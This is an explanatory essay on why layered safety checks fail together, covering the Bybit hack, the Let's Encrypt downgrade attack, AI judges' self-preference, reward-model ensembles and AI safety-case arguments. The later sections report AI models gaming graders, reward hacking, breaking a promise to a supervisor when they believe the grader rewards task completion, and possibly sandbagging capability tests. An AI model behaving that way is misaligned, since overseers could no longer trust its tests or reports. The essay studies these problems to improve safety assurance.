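Hobbs and colleagues tried this on a safety case for an example train controller, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program flagged a 29-page report because a fictional reviewer, Jane Green, had approved it within three hours of its submission. Green had also approved almost all the other verification reports. Casting doubt on all these approvals cut confidence in the main claim by 68%.

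That percentage comes from invented inputs, but a developer could run the same search on a real safety case before releasing a product. If half the argument depends on one gauge, that gauge would be worth calibrating again. The search can find only recorded factors, though, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the list of candidates is potentially endless. For example, two instruments with different serial numbers may contain the same faulty component, and the search would miss this if nobody had recorded it.

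### Three signatures and one screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though at least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded and explain that the attackers altered what the signers saw on their screens.

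Bybit's signers relied on Safe{Wallet}, an outside company's platform for transfers that need several signatures. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the attack to earlier that month, when the attackers tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer and gained control of the developer's computer. An interim investigation by the security firm Sygnia, cited in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), found that the attackers apparently used this access to insert a script aimed at Bybit's wallet.

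CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* cites Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as saying that the signers saw a legitimate transaction on the screen while the interface sent different data to their hardware wallets, the devices that produce the signatures. The attackers obtained three valid signatures on a transaction that replaced the program controlling Bybit's wallet with one of their own and then emptied the wallet.

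Requiring several signatures is an all-must-pass rule, which protects well against one careless or dishonest signer. If each of three signers would independently approve one fraudulent transfer in 100, only one in a million would get all three signatures. But suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that an attacker controls the signers' shared interface and can make any transfer look legitimate. Then the risk of approving a fraudulent transfer is at least one in 1,000, even if 30 signatures are required.

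The hardware wallets received the real transaction data, so a signer who read it with separate software before approving could have noticed that it did not match the screen. One such check would have added more protection than many more signers looking at the same interface.

### AI models that grade their own work

An AI developer might test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, gives sound medical advice and writes secure code, then use one other model to grade all the answers. The justifications based on these test suites then share an adjudicator. If the grader does not recognise a certain dosing error, every suite will pass answers that contain it. Studies by different research groups can also share a grader. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarks.

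Several studies have found that AI judges rate their own answers, or those of related models, more favourably than other judges do or objective tests justify. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works. They had 12 models write solutions to 177 problems, which came with 5,685 tests. Each model judged whether each solution passed each test. The table gives the percentage of failed tests that a judge wrongly marked as passed, for seven of the 12 judges. The family column leaves out the judge's own solutions, and its figures come from the published ratios.

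| Judge | Verdicts correct overall | Own failures passed | Own family's failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 20% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 30% | 27% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 78% | 69% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6% | 9% | 8% |

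GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, but when judging its own code it passed 128 of 337 failures. Its overall accuracy was still high because most of its code worked and it judged other models' code very well. Qwen 3 235B missed few failures of any kind, mostly because it rejected so much code, including a great deal that worked.

A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than a weak model's, and so harder for any judge to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude's. Subtler mistakes therefore probably explain part, but not all, of the twentyfold difference in how GPT-5 treated its own failures and those of unrelated models.

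The bias may come from favouritism or from a repeated misunderstanding, and either would let the same failures through. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging that code, much as an oracle can share a specification's error. Recognition may also play a part, since among the nine judges with publicly available weights, the bias on programming tests appeared only when a judge identified the code as its own.

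The bias varies a great deal with the task. On a second benchmark, of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, it was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself between 4 and 5 points out of 100 too high, and the smallest Gemma model scored itself 11 points too high, while the Llama judges showed no such bias. (The standard for comparison there was a majority vote of five AI judges, so these figures are less certain than those from the programming tests.)

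Ansari and colleagues had eight newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all the answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. This prevents a model from looking biased merely because it writes good answers.

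All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average hardly changed when the researchers removed the scoring criteria (1.26 places). It fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions, when they told the judges which model wrote each answer, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

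Judges also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it does not show whether judges also favour other models in their family. Pombal and colleagues separate self-preference from family preference, so their results are better evidence of family bias. Ansari and colleagues also lack a complete set of doctors' rankings for comparison, so they can show that judges rate their own answers unusually highly, but not how often this leads to a wrong ranking.

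A biased grader does not pass everything, so the risk is lower than if it were completely unsound, but the same problem arises. Suppose GPT-5 grades its own code in three test suites, each of which would expose a certain bug, and misses 38% of such failures. If its three verdicts were independent, the bug would get past all three suites 5.5% of the time. If it makes the same mistake each time, the figure is 38%. (Training a model against its grader can raise the figure further, because it rewards answers that the grader wrongly passes.)

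### One good judge or several poor ones

A panel of judges is not always more accurate than its best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports that on three sets of 1,000 questions, the best judge on a nine-member panel was right 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% of the time, while the panel's majority vote was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time. Panels did better in an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, but Kohli points out that the study compared them with the average judge, not the best one.

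But a developer has to know which judge is best. Kohli could identify it because 100 people had labelled every question. The best judge was a Qwen model on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a developer without such labels might easily have chosen the wrong one. The comparison also concerns majority votes, in which poor judges can outvote a good one that rejects an unsafe case. The all-must-pass rule prevents this because a single rejection is enough to fail the case.

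The gauge example shows when one good adjudicator is the better choice. Suppose the workshop could instead use a different cheap gauge for each of its three valves, where each gauge has a 15% chance of the same fault, or one expensive gauge for all three, with a 1% chance of that fault.

| How the workshop sets the valves | Risk if all faults are independent | Risk if nothing is known about dependence |
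|---|---|---|
| One cheap gauge | 15% | 15% to 16.7% |
| Three cheap gauges | 0.8% | 0% to 16.7% |
| One expensive gauge | 1.0% | 1% to 3.0% |

(The last column still assumes that a shared gauge's accuracy has no effect on how often the valves stick.)

Three cheap gauges are slightly better than one expensive gauge if their faults are independent. But if they all came from one bad batch, they could be as bad as a single cheap gauge. A workshop should therefore buy the expensive gauge unless it has evidence that the cheap ones fail independently. If it can afford three expensive gauges, it could do even better.

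AI judges from different companies share more errors than you might expect from their different brands. On the first set of questions, Kohli's nine judges were wrong in 9% of the cases where they all agreed. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. On the programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. For the panel, which included GPT-5, the factor was about four.

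Developers can avoid some of these problems by using a program instead of a model as the judge when a program can settle the question, as it can when tests run the code. When they need a model, they should measure how often the judge misses the assessed model's failures, as Ghanem proposes for code review. A general accuracy test would have made GPT-5 look like the best available judge of its own code.

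## Inputs selected because they pass every check

A miss rate describes how a check performs on a particular population of unsafe cases. If an airport's metal detector lets through one knife in ten, that figure comes from the knives that passengers or testers happened to carry. A smuggler who buys the same detector, tests knives at home and packs only one that passes will get through every time.

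Adding two more detectors would not help if the smuggler could test knives against all three and choose one that they all miss. If the detectors miss 10%, 5% and 2% of ordinary knives, the minimum rule correctly implies that at most 2% of ordinary knives get past all three. But each detector misses 100% of the knives selected this way, so the rule's bound for those knives is 100%, which gives no protection.

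### How many attempts a search needs

If the three detectors' misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.01%, the same as for the three relief valves. One attempt at random then has a one in 10,000 chance of success. With a joint miss rate of m, the chance that at least one of n random attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of passing every check, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% after 100 attempts, 10% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. A reported risk of 0.01% per attempt therefore means a very low overall risk if attackers can try once, but a high one if they can try 10,000 times. If the checks all miss the same inputs, the joint miss rate rises to 2%, and attackers have a 64% chance of success after only 50 attempts.

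A search that learns from its failures needs fewer attempts. A bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, so a thief who tries them in order needs about 500 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can solve them one at a time and needs at most 30. Similarly, if an attacker can tell which of three checks rejected an attempt, and can fix that problem without spoiling the rest, getting past the checks one by one takes 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 attempts on average, instead of 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000. Most of the benefit of having three checks is then lost.

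### Checking a website from several places

Certificate authorities face attackers who choose their targets and timing. A web certificate ties a site's name to a cryptographic key, so a browser can tell a bank's real website from an imitation. Before issuing one, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. It typically gives the applicant a random value to publish on the site or in the domain's address records, then checks whether it is there.

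The authority's check is vulnerable because networks on the Internet largely accept each other's announcements of which addresses they can reach without verifying them. An attacker who announces a route to someone else's addresses can receive traffic meant for those addresses, including the authority's request, and can then send back the right answer.

Such a hijack often affects only part of the Internet, so an authority can protect itself by checking from several places. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, began doing this in February 2020. It checked from four locations and required the right answer from at least three. This rule is slightly weaker than requiring all four to pass, because it tolerates one failure.

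The method assumes that an attacker who fools one location will probably not fool the others. *F-PKI* (2021) notes that the method stops only attackers who cannot hijack all the locations at once. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues therefore base the method's security on "sufficiently diverse vantage points" in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*.

The assumption holds up well for attackers who do not adapt to the extra locations. According to *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020), adding one location raises the chance of catching a localised hijack from 61% to 84%. The miss rate falls from 39% to 16%, close to the 15% expected from two equally good, independent locations. With two extra locations, the chance of catching the hijack exceeds 90% for 74% of the 1.8 million domains studied.

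#### How an attacker removed the independence

Dai, Shulman and Waidner (2021), in *Let's Downgrade Let's Encrypt*, found a way to make the four locations fail together. They looked at nameservers, the computers that answer questions about a domain's addresses. Each domain has several, and each of Let's Encrypt's locations picked one at random. Suppose a domain has three nameservers and an attacker can intercept the traffic of one. The chance that at least three of the four locations pick that one is 1 in 9, and the attacker cannot tell in advance when this will happen.

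The software at each location was also sensibly designed to avoid nameservers that were slow or had recently failed to reply. Dai and colleagues showed that an outside attacker could exploit this. Because Let's Encrypt used a small, fixed set of locations, the attacker could prepare each one in advance by making all the nameservers but one look unreliable. All four locations would then query the remaining nameserver, which the attacker had chosen because its traffic was easy to intercept. In the example, this raises the chance that enough locations use the same vulnerable nameserver from 1 in 9 to certainty.

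Dai and colleagues' dataset contained a million domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. The attack could force validation onto a single nameserver for 24.53% of them, and it produced fraudulent certificates for more than 107,000, about a tenth of the dataset. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers attacked the real Let's Encrypt only with a domain of their own, and used a copy of the system built on their own network for everyone else's domains. They also tested other major authorities and found them all equally vulnerable.

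All four locations worked properly during this attack, but their independence came from random choices, and the attacker removed the randomness. Measuring how often the locations failed together in normal operation would not have revealed the problem. Dai and colleagues notified Let's Encrypt. They still call validation from several locations "the right way to go", provided that its designers avoid such pitfalls.

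#### An industry-wide rule

One careful authority cannot protect a domain by itself. Browsers accept certificates from several hundred authorities, and most domains do not restrict which of them may issue one. An attacker turned away by Let's Encrypt can look for an authority with weaker checks and apply there. Although the locations that one authority uses back each other up, separate authorities do not, so a domain is no safer than the weakest authority that can issue a certificate for it.

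This is why a common standard helps. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) requires certificate authorities to confirm their checks from several network locations. It cites recent cases in which attackers hijacked routes, obtained certificates and impersonated secure websites. All 22 authorities that voted supported it, and no browser maker voted against it.

The rule came into force in stages. SSL.com, one of the authorities, introduced the checks on 15 March 2025 with partial enforcement, according to its *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) Arrives*. Since 15 September 2025, authorities across the industry have had to refuse a certificate if the remote checks do not support the main one. SwissSign, another authority, says the minimum on that date was two remote locations at least 500 kilometres apart, rising to five locations by December 2026.

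The CA/Browser Forum says it aims to make a certain kind of routing attack "more difficult", which is more modest than claiming that the remaining risk equals several small probabilities multiplied together.

### Does correlation matter against an intelligent adversary?

Some critics object that studies of correlated failures are irrelevant to deliberate attacks, because an intelligent adversary can make failures coincide that would never have done so by accident. They argue that little can be learned about security from measurements such as Yang's, since the dangerous actions Yang used were not designed to get past the checks. The attack on Let's Encrypt supports the objection, because the failures it caused were nearly independent until someone deliberately made them coincide. Adaptive attackers have also defeated published layered defences for AI systems.

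The objection is right that nobody should multiply miss rates from ordinary cases to estimate how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. But diverse checks can still help, because they leave fewer inputs that every check misses, and a smaller set of such inputs is usually harder to find.

The extra time matters most when failed attempts have consequences. Suppose that each rejected attempt has probability d of getting the attacker noticed and shut out. An attacker who tries at random will succeed before this happens with probability

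m / (m + (1 − m)d).

If d is 1% and the three detectors' misses are independent, so that m is 0.01%, the attacker succeeds about 1% of the time. If the misses overlap completely, so that m is 2%, the attacker succeeds 67% of the time. The individual miss rates are the same in both cases, so correlation causes the entire difference. An attacker who can defeat the checks one at a time, as in the 80-attempt search, succeeds about half the time even when the misses are independent. A defender can therefore gain a lot by hiding which check rejected an attempt and by investigating rejections.

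Diversity can also limit what an attacker can do. Dai and colleagues cite simulations in which validation from several locations detected 94% of hijacks. More than 90% of the networks on the Internet could not hijack the majority of domains because of where they were located, however skilled the attacker. The downgrade attack got around this by changing which nameserver the locations queried, but the protection still covered many attackers who would have succeeded against a single location.

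Checks are most useful against an adversary when defeating one does not help defeat the next. Bybit's three signers all relied on one interface, so defeating one signer's check helped defeat the others.

Correlation studies are still informative, but more so when they find a high joint miss rate. If two checks miss the same 5% of ordinary attacks, an attacker needs only about 20 random attempts on average, and a skilled one may need fewer. If the joint miss rate on ordinary attacks is very low, a random search will take a long time, but a directed search may not. The defender has to pay someone to run a directed search to find out.

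### The best of a thousand

Selection can make safety scores misleading even when nobody is trying to game them. Suppose a developer produces 1,000 versions of a model, gives each one four safety scores, and releases the version whose lowest score is highest. The four scores are separate estimates of the same quality, and each contains some random error. If all the versions are equally safe, the one released was chosen only because its random errors were favorable.

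The lowest of four scores is a cautious estimate for a typical version. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is too low by about 1 standard deviation of a single score's error, but for the winning version it is too high by about the same amount. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner's lowest score is 2.6 standard deviations too high, not much better than the 3.2 for a developer who uses only one score.

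The table also shows the results if the developer averages the four scores instead. All figures are errors in the estimate, measured in standard deviations of a single score's error.

| How the developer rates each version | Typical version | Best of 1,000 | Increase from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0 | +3.2 | 3.2 |
| Average of four, correlation 0.8 | 0 | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowest of four, correlation 0.8 | −0.5 | +2.6 | 3.1 |
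| Average of four, independent | 0 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lowest of four, independent | −1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |

The lowest score overestimates the selected version's safety by less than the average does, but only because it started lower. When the errors are independent, selection raises the lowest score by 2.0 standard deviations and the average by 1.6. The lowest score depends on one extreme value, so it varies more between versions, and selection picks up more chance error. A developer who wants a cautious figure could subtract a fixed amount from the average without changing the ranking. The lowest score's smaller overestimate is therefore not evidence that it is better for choosing the safest version.

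Real versions differ in quality, so selection usually does some good. Suppose the developer uses one score, and the versions' true safety varies as much as the score's error does. The winner of 1,000 will then appear to be 4.6 standard deviations of true safety better than average but will really be 2.3 better, so half of its apparent advantage is scoring error. Scoring it again with the same judges may not reveal the error, because a judge that overrated an answer for its confident tone will probably do so again.

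The overestimate grows slowly as the search gets larger. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that when a developer picks the best of K candidates by the judges' average score, the expected overestimate is at most

√(2v log K),

apart from any constant bias. Here v is roughly the variance of the average's error, and the tails of the error distribution must be no heavier than a normal distribution's. For a single score, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the limit only from 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations. More judges reduce v, but only by cancelling errors that they do not share. The result also covers a search that learns as it goes, on condition that the errors stay within the same limits given everything the search has found so far. A search that has discovered a weakness in the judges can easily break that condition.

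Afrin and Shihab show that looking for disagreement between judges, as many engineers would, cannot detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds ten points to answers with a confident tone, the scores will be the same as if those answers really were ten points better, however many judges there are. To tell the two situations apart, the developer needs outside evidence about quality, such as a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

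### The lowest of many critics

Researchers have used the minimum in this way for years in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. In the offline version, it learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and results without trying anything itself. A neural network called a critic estimates how well each action will turn out, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. This is often an action that does not appear in the recordings and that the critic overrates.

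An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained many critics and used the lowest estimate. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the expected minimum of N of them is

average − c(N) × standard deviation,

where c(N) is about 0.6 for two critics and 3.0 for 500. Critics trained on the same recordings tend to agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the minimum lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions most. This simple change beat the leading method of the time on several simulated tasks.

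On one task, however, learning reliably took 500 critics. An and colleagues traced the problem to critics that had become too similar. When the critics' estimates all rose in the same direction, their estimates for unfamiliar actions in that direction were also similar, so the minimum was hardly lower than any one of them. Training the critics to differ cut the number needed to about a tenth.

The cautious estimate can also go wrong if the critics learn from it. Many programs train all the critics on one shared, pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) proves that this can produce higher estimates than using no caution. With the average minus the standard deviation as the pessimistic estimate, this happened in 221 of 1,000 simulated runs. The effect cannot occur if each critic learns from its own target.

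More recent work describes the same trade-off. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that adding critics increases pessimism uniformly, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method often needs a large ensemble unless something keeps the critics diverse.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to score highly on a reward model. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. If a developer optimises against it for long enough, the reward often keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

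In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried several ways to combine five reward models, including taking the lowest score. They argue that taking the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one of the five does not overrate the answer. A larger reward model stood in for human judges, and they mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate human disagreement.

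Selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers to each question by minimum score caused no overoptimisation, while selecting by average score did when the data contained wrong labels. When the model was trained by reinforcement learning instead, using the minimum reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion after using human preference data to compare reward models that shared their initial training with reward models trained separately from the start. The separately trained models made more varied errors and worked better in combination. On one summarising task, the best of 64 summaries, as chosen by a single reward model, beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised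 this to 87.3% if they shared their initial training and 90% if they did not. Taking the minimum score was generally worse than the alternatives, although it slightly beat the average for small reward models on this task.

None of the ensembles prevented the most visible kinds of reward hacking. A chatbot trained for helpfulness began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. In each case all five reward models gave these outputs higher scores, so the lowest score rose too. Training had produced outputs unlike any in the reward models' training data, and all five models made the same error in scoring them.

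Coste and colleagues' condition explains the difference between the two studies. Taking the minimum works when at least one reward model gives a bad answer a low score, but the reward models in the second study often made the same mistakes. That study, *Helping or Herding?*, also used real human preferences, whereas the first used a larger model to represent them.

The minimum is still in use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a version of it for training directly on people's preferences. Taking the minimum is most useful when, as *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes, a model rewarded for a high average score quickly finds answers that fool some members of the ensemble but not others. Such an answer can have a high average, but its lowest score will be low. Averaging also has theoretical support.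 *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough, and that averaging several reward models can bring the learned reward closer to the true one.

#### The minimum against the average in 2026

Afrin and Shihab compared the minimum with five other rules for choosing answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Using the minimum gave a correct answer for 13 of those 44, using the average for 12, and using the judge that had done best on earlier problems for 9. The one-problem difference between the minimum and the average is well within chance, so the minimum was no better than the average.

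After Afrin and Shihab removed the constant part of the error for each problem, the scores of the chosen answers were more inflated under the minimum than under the average. The table of 1,000 versions shows the same pattern. Their experiment covered one task and a model that got only 3% of its answers right, so stronger models might give different results. Using five judges instead of one did improve the choice of answers and reduce the inflation.

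#### How a shared error spreads

Training can also extend a shared error beyond the cases that the judges marked. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with AI judges marking the answers. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training on 750 questions that included those 12, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the other former-state capitals it could name before, even though none of them had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of these capitals right, so training had not erased most of the answers.

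Using a panel did not solve the problem. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the models trained on those votes lost 85% and 95% of the category. Requiring unanimous acceptance at the same thresholds would have rejected the same answers, since at least three judges had already rejected each one.

These errors were false alarms, so they made the models less useful rather than less safe. Misses may spread differently. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model usually learned to give that answer only to that question. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge's misses are therefore more likely to spread if they follow a pattern, such as accepting anything that sounds professional.

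### Models that learn to please their grader

Training selects general habits as well as individual answers. One habit that earns high marks in almost any test is working out what the grader will reward and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues the developers' goals.

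Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents which implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
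4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, although the trend varied from test to test.

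In a second experiment, researchers studied versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating models' by 86.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is mainly reward-seeking. The model passes ten safety tests, but a reward-seeking model would recognise each test and pass it as often as a well-intentioned model would. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is reward-seeking is still 30%. Ten more tests of the same kind would not change this, and neither would judging the model by its lowest score, because a reward-seeking model has learned to raise all its scores. The joint miss set here includes reward-seeking models as a whole type, and training may have made them more common.

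The o3 results come from unfinished versions without safety training, so they do not show how often the released model behaves this way. The method also depends on beliefs that the researchers implanted in the models. They had good reason not to describe the grader in the prompt instead, because models sometimes recognised such a description as a test and gave the answer the evaluators seemed to want. A safety test can distinguish the two types of model only if a reward-seeking model would do worse on it, which requires that model to lack information about what the grader rewards or to have false beliefs about it.

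## Layered safety arguments for AI systems

A model that has learned to please its grader can pass every safety test without being safe, so besides testing, AI developers restrict what a model can access, filter its answers and monitor how people use it.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could offer into four kinds. They compared each to a reason for believing that a robber will not steal a diamond:

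- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. (The robber is an infant.)
- Control: the system could not cause one under the developer's restrictions. (The robber is in jail.)
- Trustworthiness: the system would not cause one even though it could. (The robber does not steal.)
- Deference: credible AI advisers say that the system is safe. (The head of the security service says that the diamond is secure.)

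Inability, control and trustworthiness are redundant arguments, because any one of them would prevent a catastrophe if it were true. Deference to an adviser's opinion prevents nothing by itself, so it can only add evidence for one of the other three.

| Pair | Relationship | What could make both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability and control | Redundant | Testers underestimate what the system can do |
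| Inability and trustworthiness | Redundant | The system hides its abilities and intentions during tests |
| Control and trustworthiness | Redundant for a single system | Developers misjudge which of their systems they can trust |
| Deference and trustworthiness | Jointly necessary for the adviser, redundant evidence about other systems | The adviser and the system have the same flaw |
| Deference and inability | Redundant evidence if the adviser does its own tests | The adviser relies on the developer's capability tests |
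| Deference and control | Redundant evidence if the adviser does its own tests | The adviser relies on the developer's account of its controls |

Inability and control arguments both rely on a red team (people who play the attacker) to list ways of causing harm and check whether the system can carry them out, so both may be wrong if the red team overlooks a method. Clymer and colleagues warn that advanced systems might deliberately do badly on capability tests, and such a system would probably behave well on trustworthiness tests too. One of their trustworthiness arguments also depends on inability, since it claims that the system is not capable enough to fake good behaviour.

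A deference argument needs a separate argument that the adviser is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues suggest consulting several AI advisers, arguing that they are unlikely to be "wrong in a correlated way" unless they are faking good behaviour. That claim is hard to accept because, as Kohli's panel of judges shows, ordinary mistakes can be correlated too.

The 2024 report did allow for dependence in its formulas. For two redundant claims A and B, it gives

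P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A, given that B is false)] × [1 − P(B)].

Suppose a developer is 70% sure that a model cannot copy itself across the internet. The developer also has controls, which work only if nobody steals the model and the monitoring is good enough. With 5% doubt about theft and 10% doubt about monitoring, doubt about the controls could be as high as 15%. If it is 15% and independent of the doubt about the model's inability, the combined doubt is 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5%. But the developer designed the controls for a model that seemed unable to copy itself. If they would fail 40% of the time with a model that can, the combined doubt is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. Multiplying is correct in both cases, but the developer needs evidence of how often the controls would fail if the model could copy itself, and separate tests of inability and control do not provide it.

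Some of the redundancy also disappears as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rated capability tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expected them to stop working for very capable systems. They predicted that developers would rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness and finally deference. Inability is already hard to argue for cyber attacks, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both have a "Critical" cybersecurity rating (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

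### A template that assumes independent layers

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and presents a reusable template for AI safety cases. Two of the template's argument types combine several protections. A layered safety argument covers "independent assurance layers", such as data, model and governance. A barrier argument claims that "multiple independent safeguards" exist, so that one can fail without causing harm.

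The word "independent" does different work in the two arguments. In the template's main layered example, an AI system that evaluates documents has to pass four layers:

- The developer has classified the system's risks and approved it.
- The system scores above 95% on fairness and robustness tests.
- Only approved users can change the model's parameters.
- Staff detect and log incidents within 24 hours.

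According to the example, a system that passes all four layers is safe. But the layers deal with different problems, and restricting who can change the model does not correct an unfair one. All four layers are necessary, so an assessor with 5% doubt about each may have up to 20% doubt about the whole. If the layers were statistically independent, the doubt would still be 18.5%. Calling them "independent" is useful here only if it means that each layer meets its own standard.

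Barrier arguments need statistical independence. The template's example is a content filter with human review behind it. Suppose the filter misses 10% of unsafe content and the reviewers miss 10% of the unsafe content they see. If they review everything, and their misses are independent of the filter's, only 1% gets through. But many organisations would save effort by sending reviewers only the content the filter flags. The reviewers would then never see the 10% that the filter missed, and would wrongly clear 10% of the 90% it caught. In total, 19% would get through, nearly twice as much as with the filter alone.

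To support a claim of independence, a developer would first need to show which cases reach each barrier, and who built and tested it. The developer could then test the reviewers on unsafe content that the filter had missed, much as Ghanem proposes for code review. If the reviewers miss 40% of it, the joint miss rate is 4%, not 1%. If the true joint miss rate is 1%, the developer would typically need to test about 600 unsafe cases to show with 95% confidence that it is below 2%.

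Lee and colleagues list independence among their quality criteria for evidence, but they call for a correlation analysis only in their pattern for combining numerical thresholds. A barrier argument needs that analysis at least as much. Lee and colleagues also found that many published safety cases do not specify whether their evidence is independent.

Their own case study shows how easily an assessor can measure the wrong thing. A government process for evaluating tenders used two human reviewers, and a pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. The designers sensibly chose not to train the model on past decisions, partly to avoid "artificial correlation". They then measured how often the two reviewers in each pair disagreed on 200 synthetic tenders. The rate was 3.0% for the human pair and 2.8% for the mixed pair, a difference of less than one tender.

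Lee and colleagues count the lower disagreement between reviewers in the new system's favour, but it could mean either that the reviews are better or that the reviewers' errors overlap more. Two identical reviewers, for example, would never disagree but would share every mistake. The more their errors overlap, the less able a second reviewer is to catch the first one's mistakes, which is its job.

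### How OpenAI combines its safeguards

AI companies have described their safeguards as layers. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind, in a 2025 account of its approach, appeals to defence in depth against misuse. In December 2025, Coulton reported in *OpenAI* that OpenAI planned to reduce risk through a "layered safety stack". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*, the company's reason is that attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques, so no single safeguard is enough.

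In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's defence in depth from training to public release.

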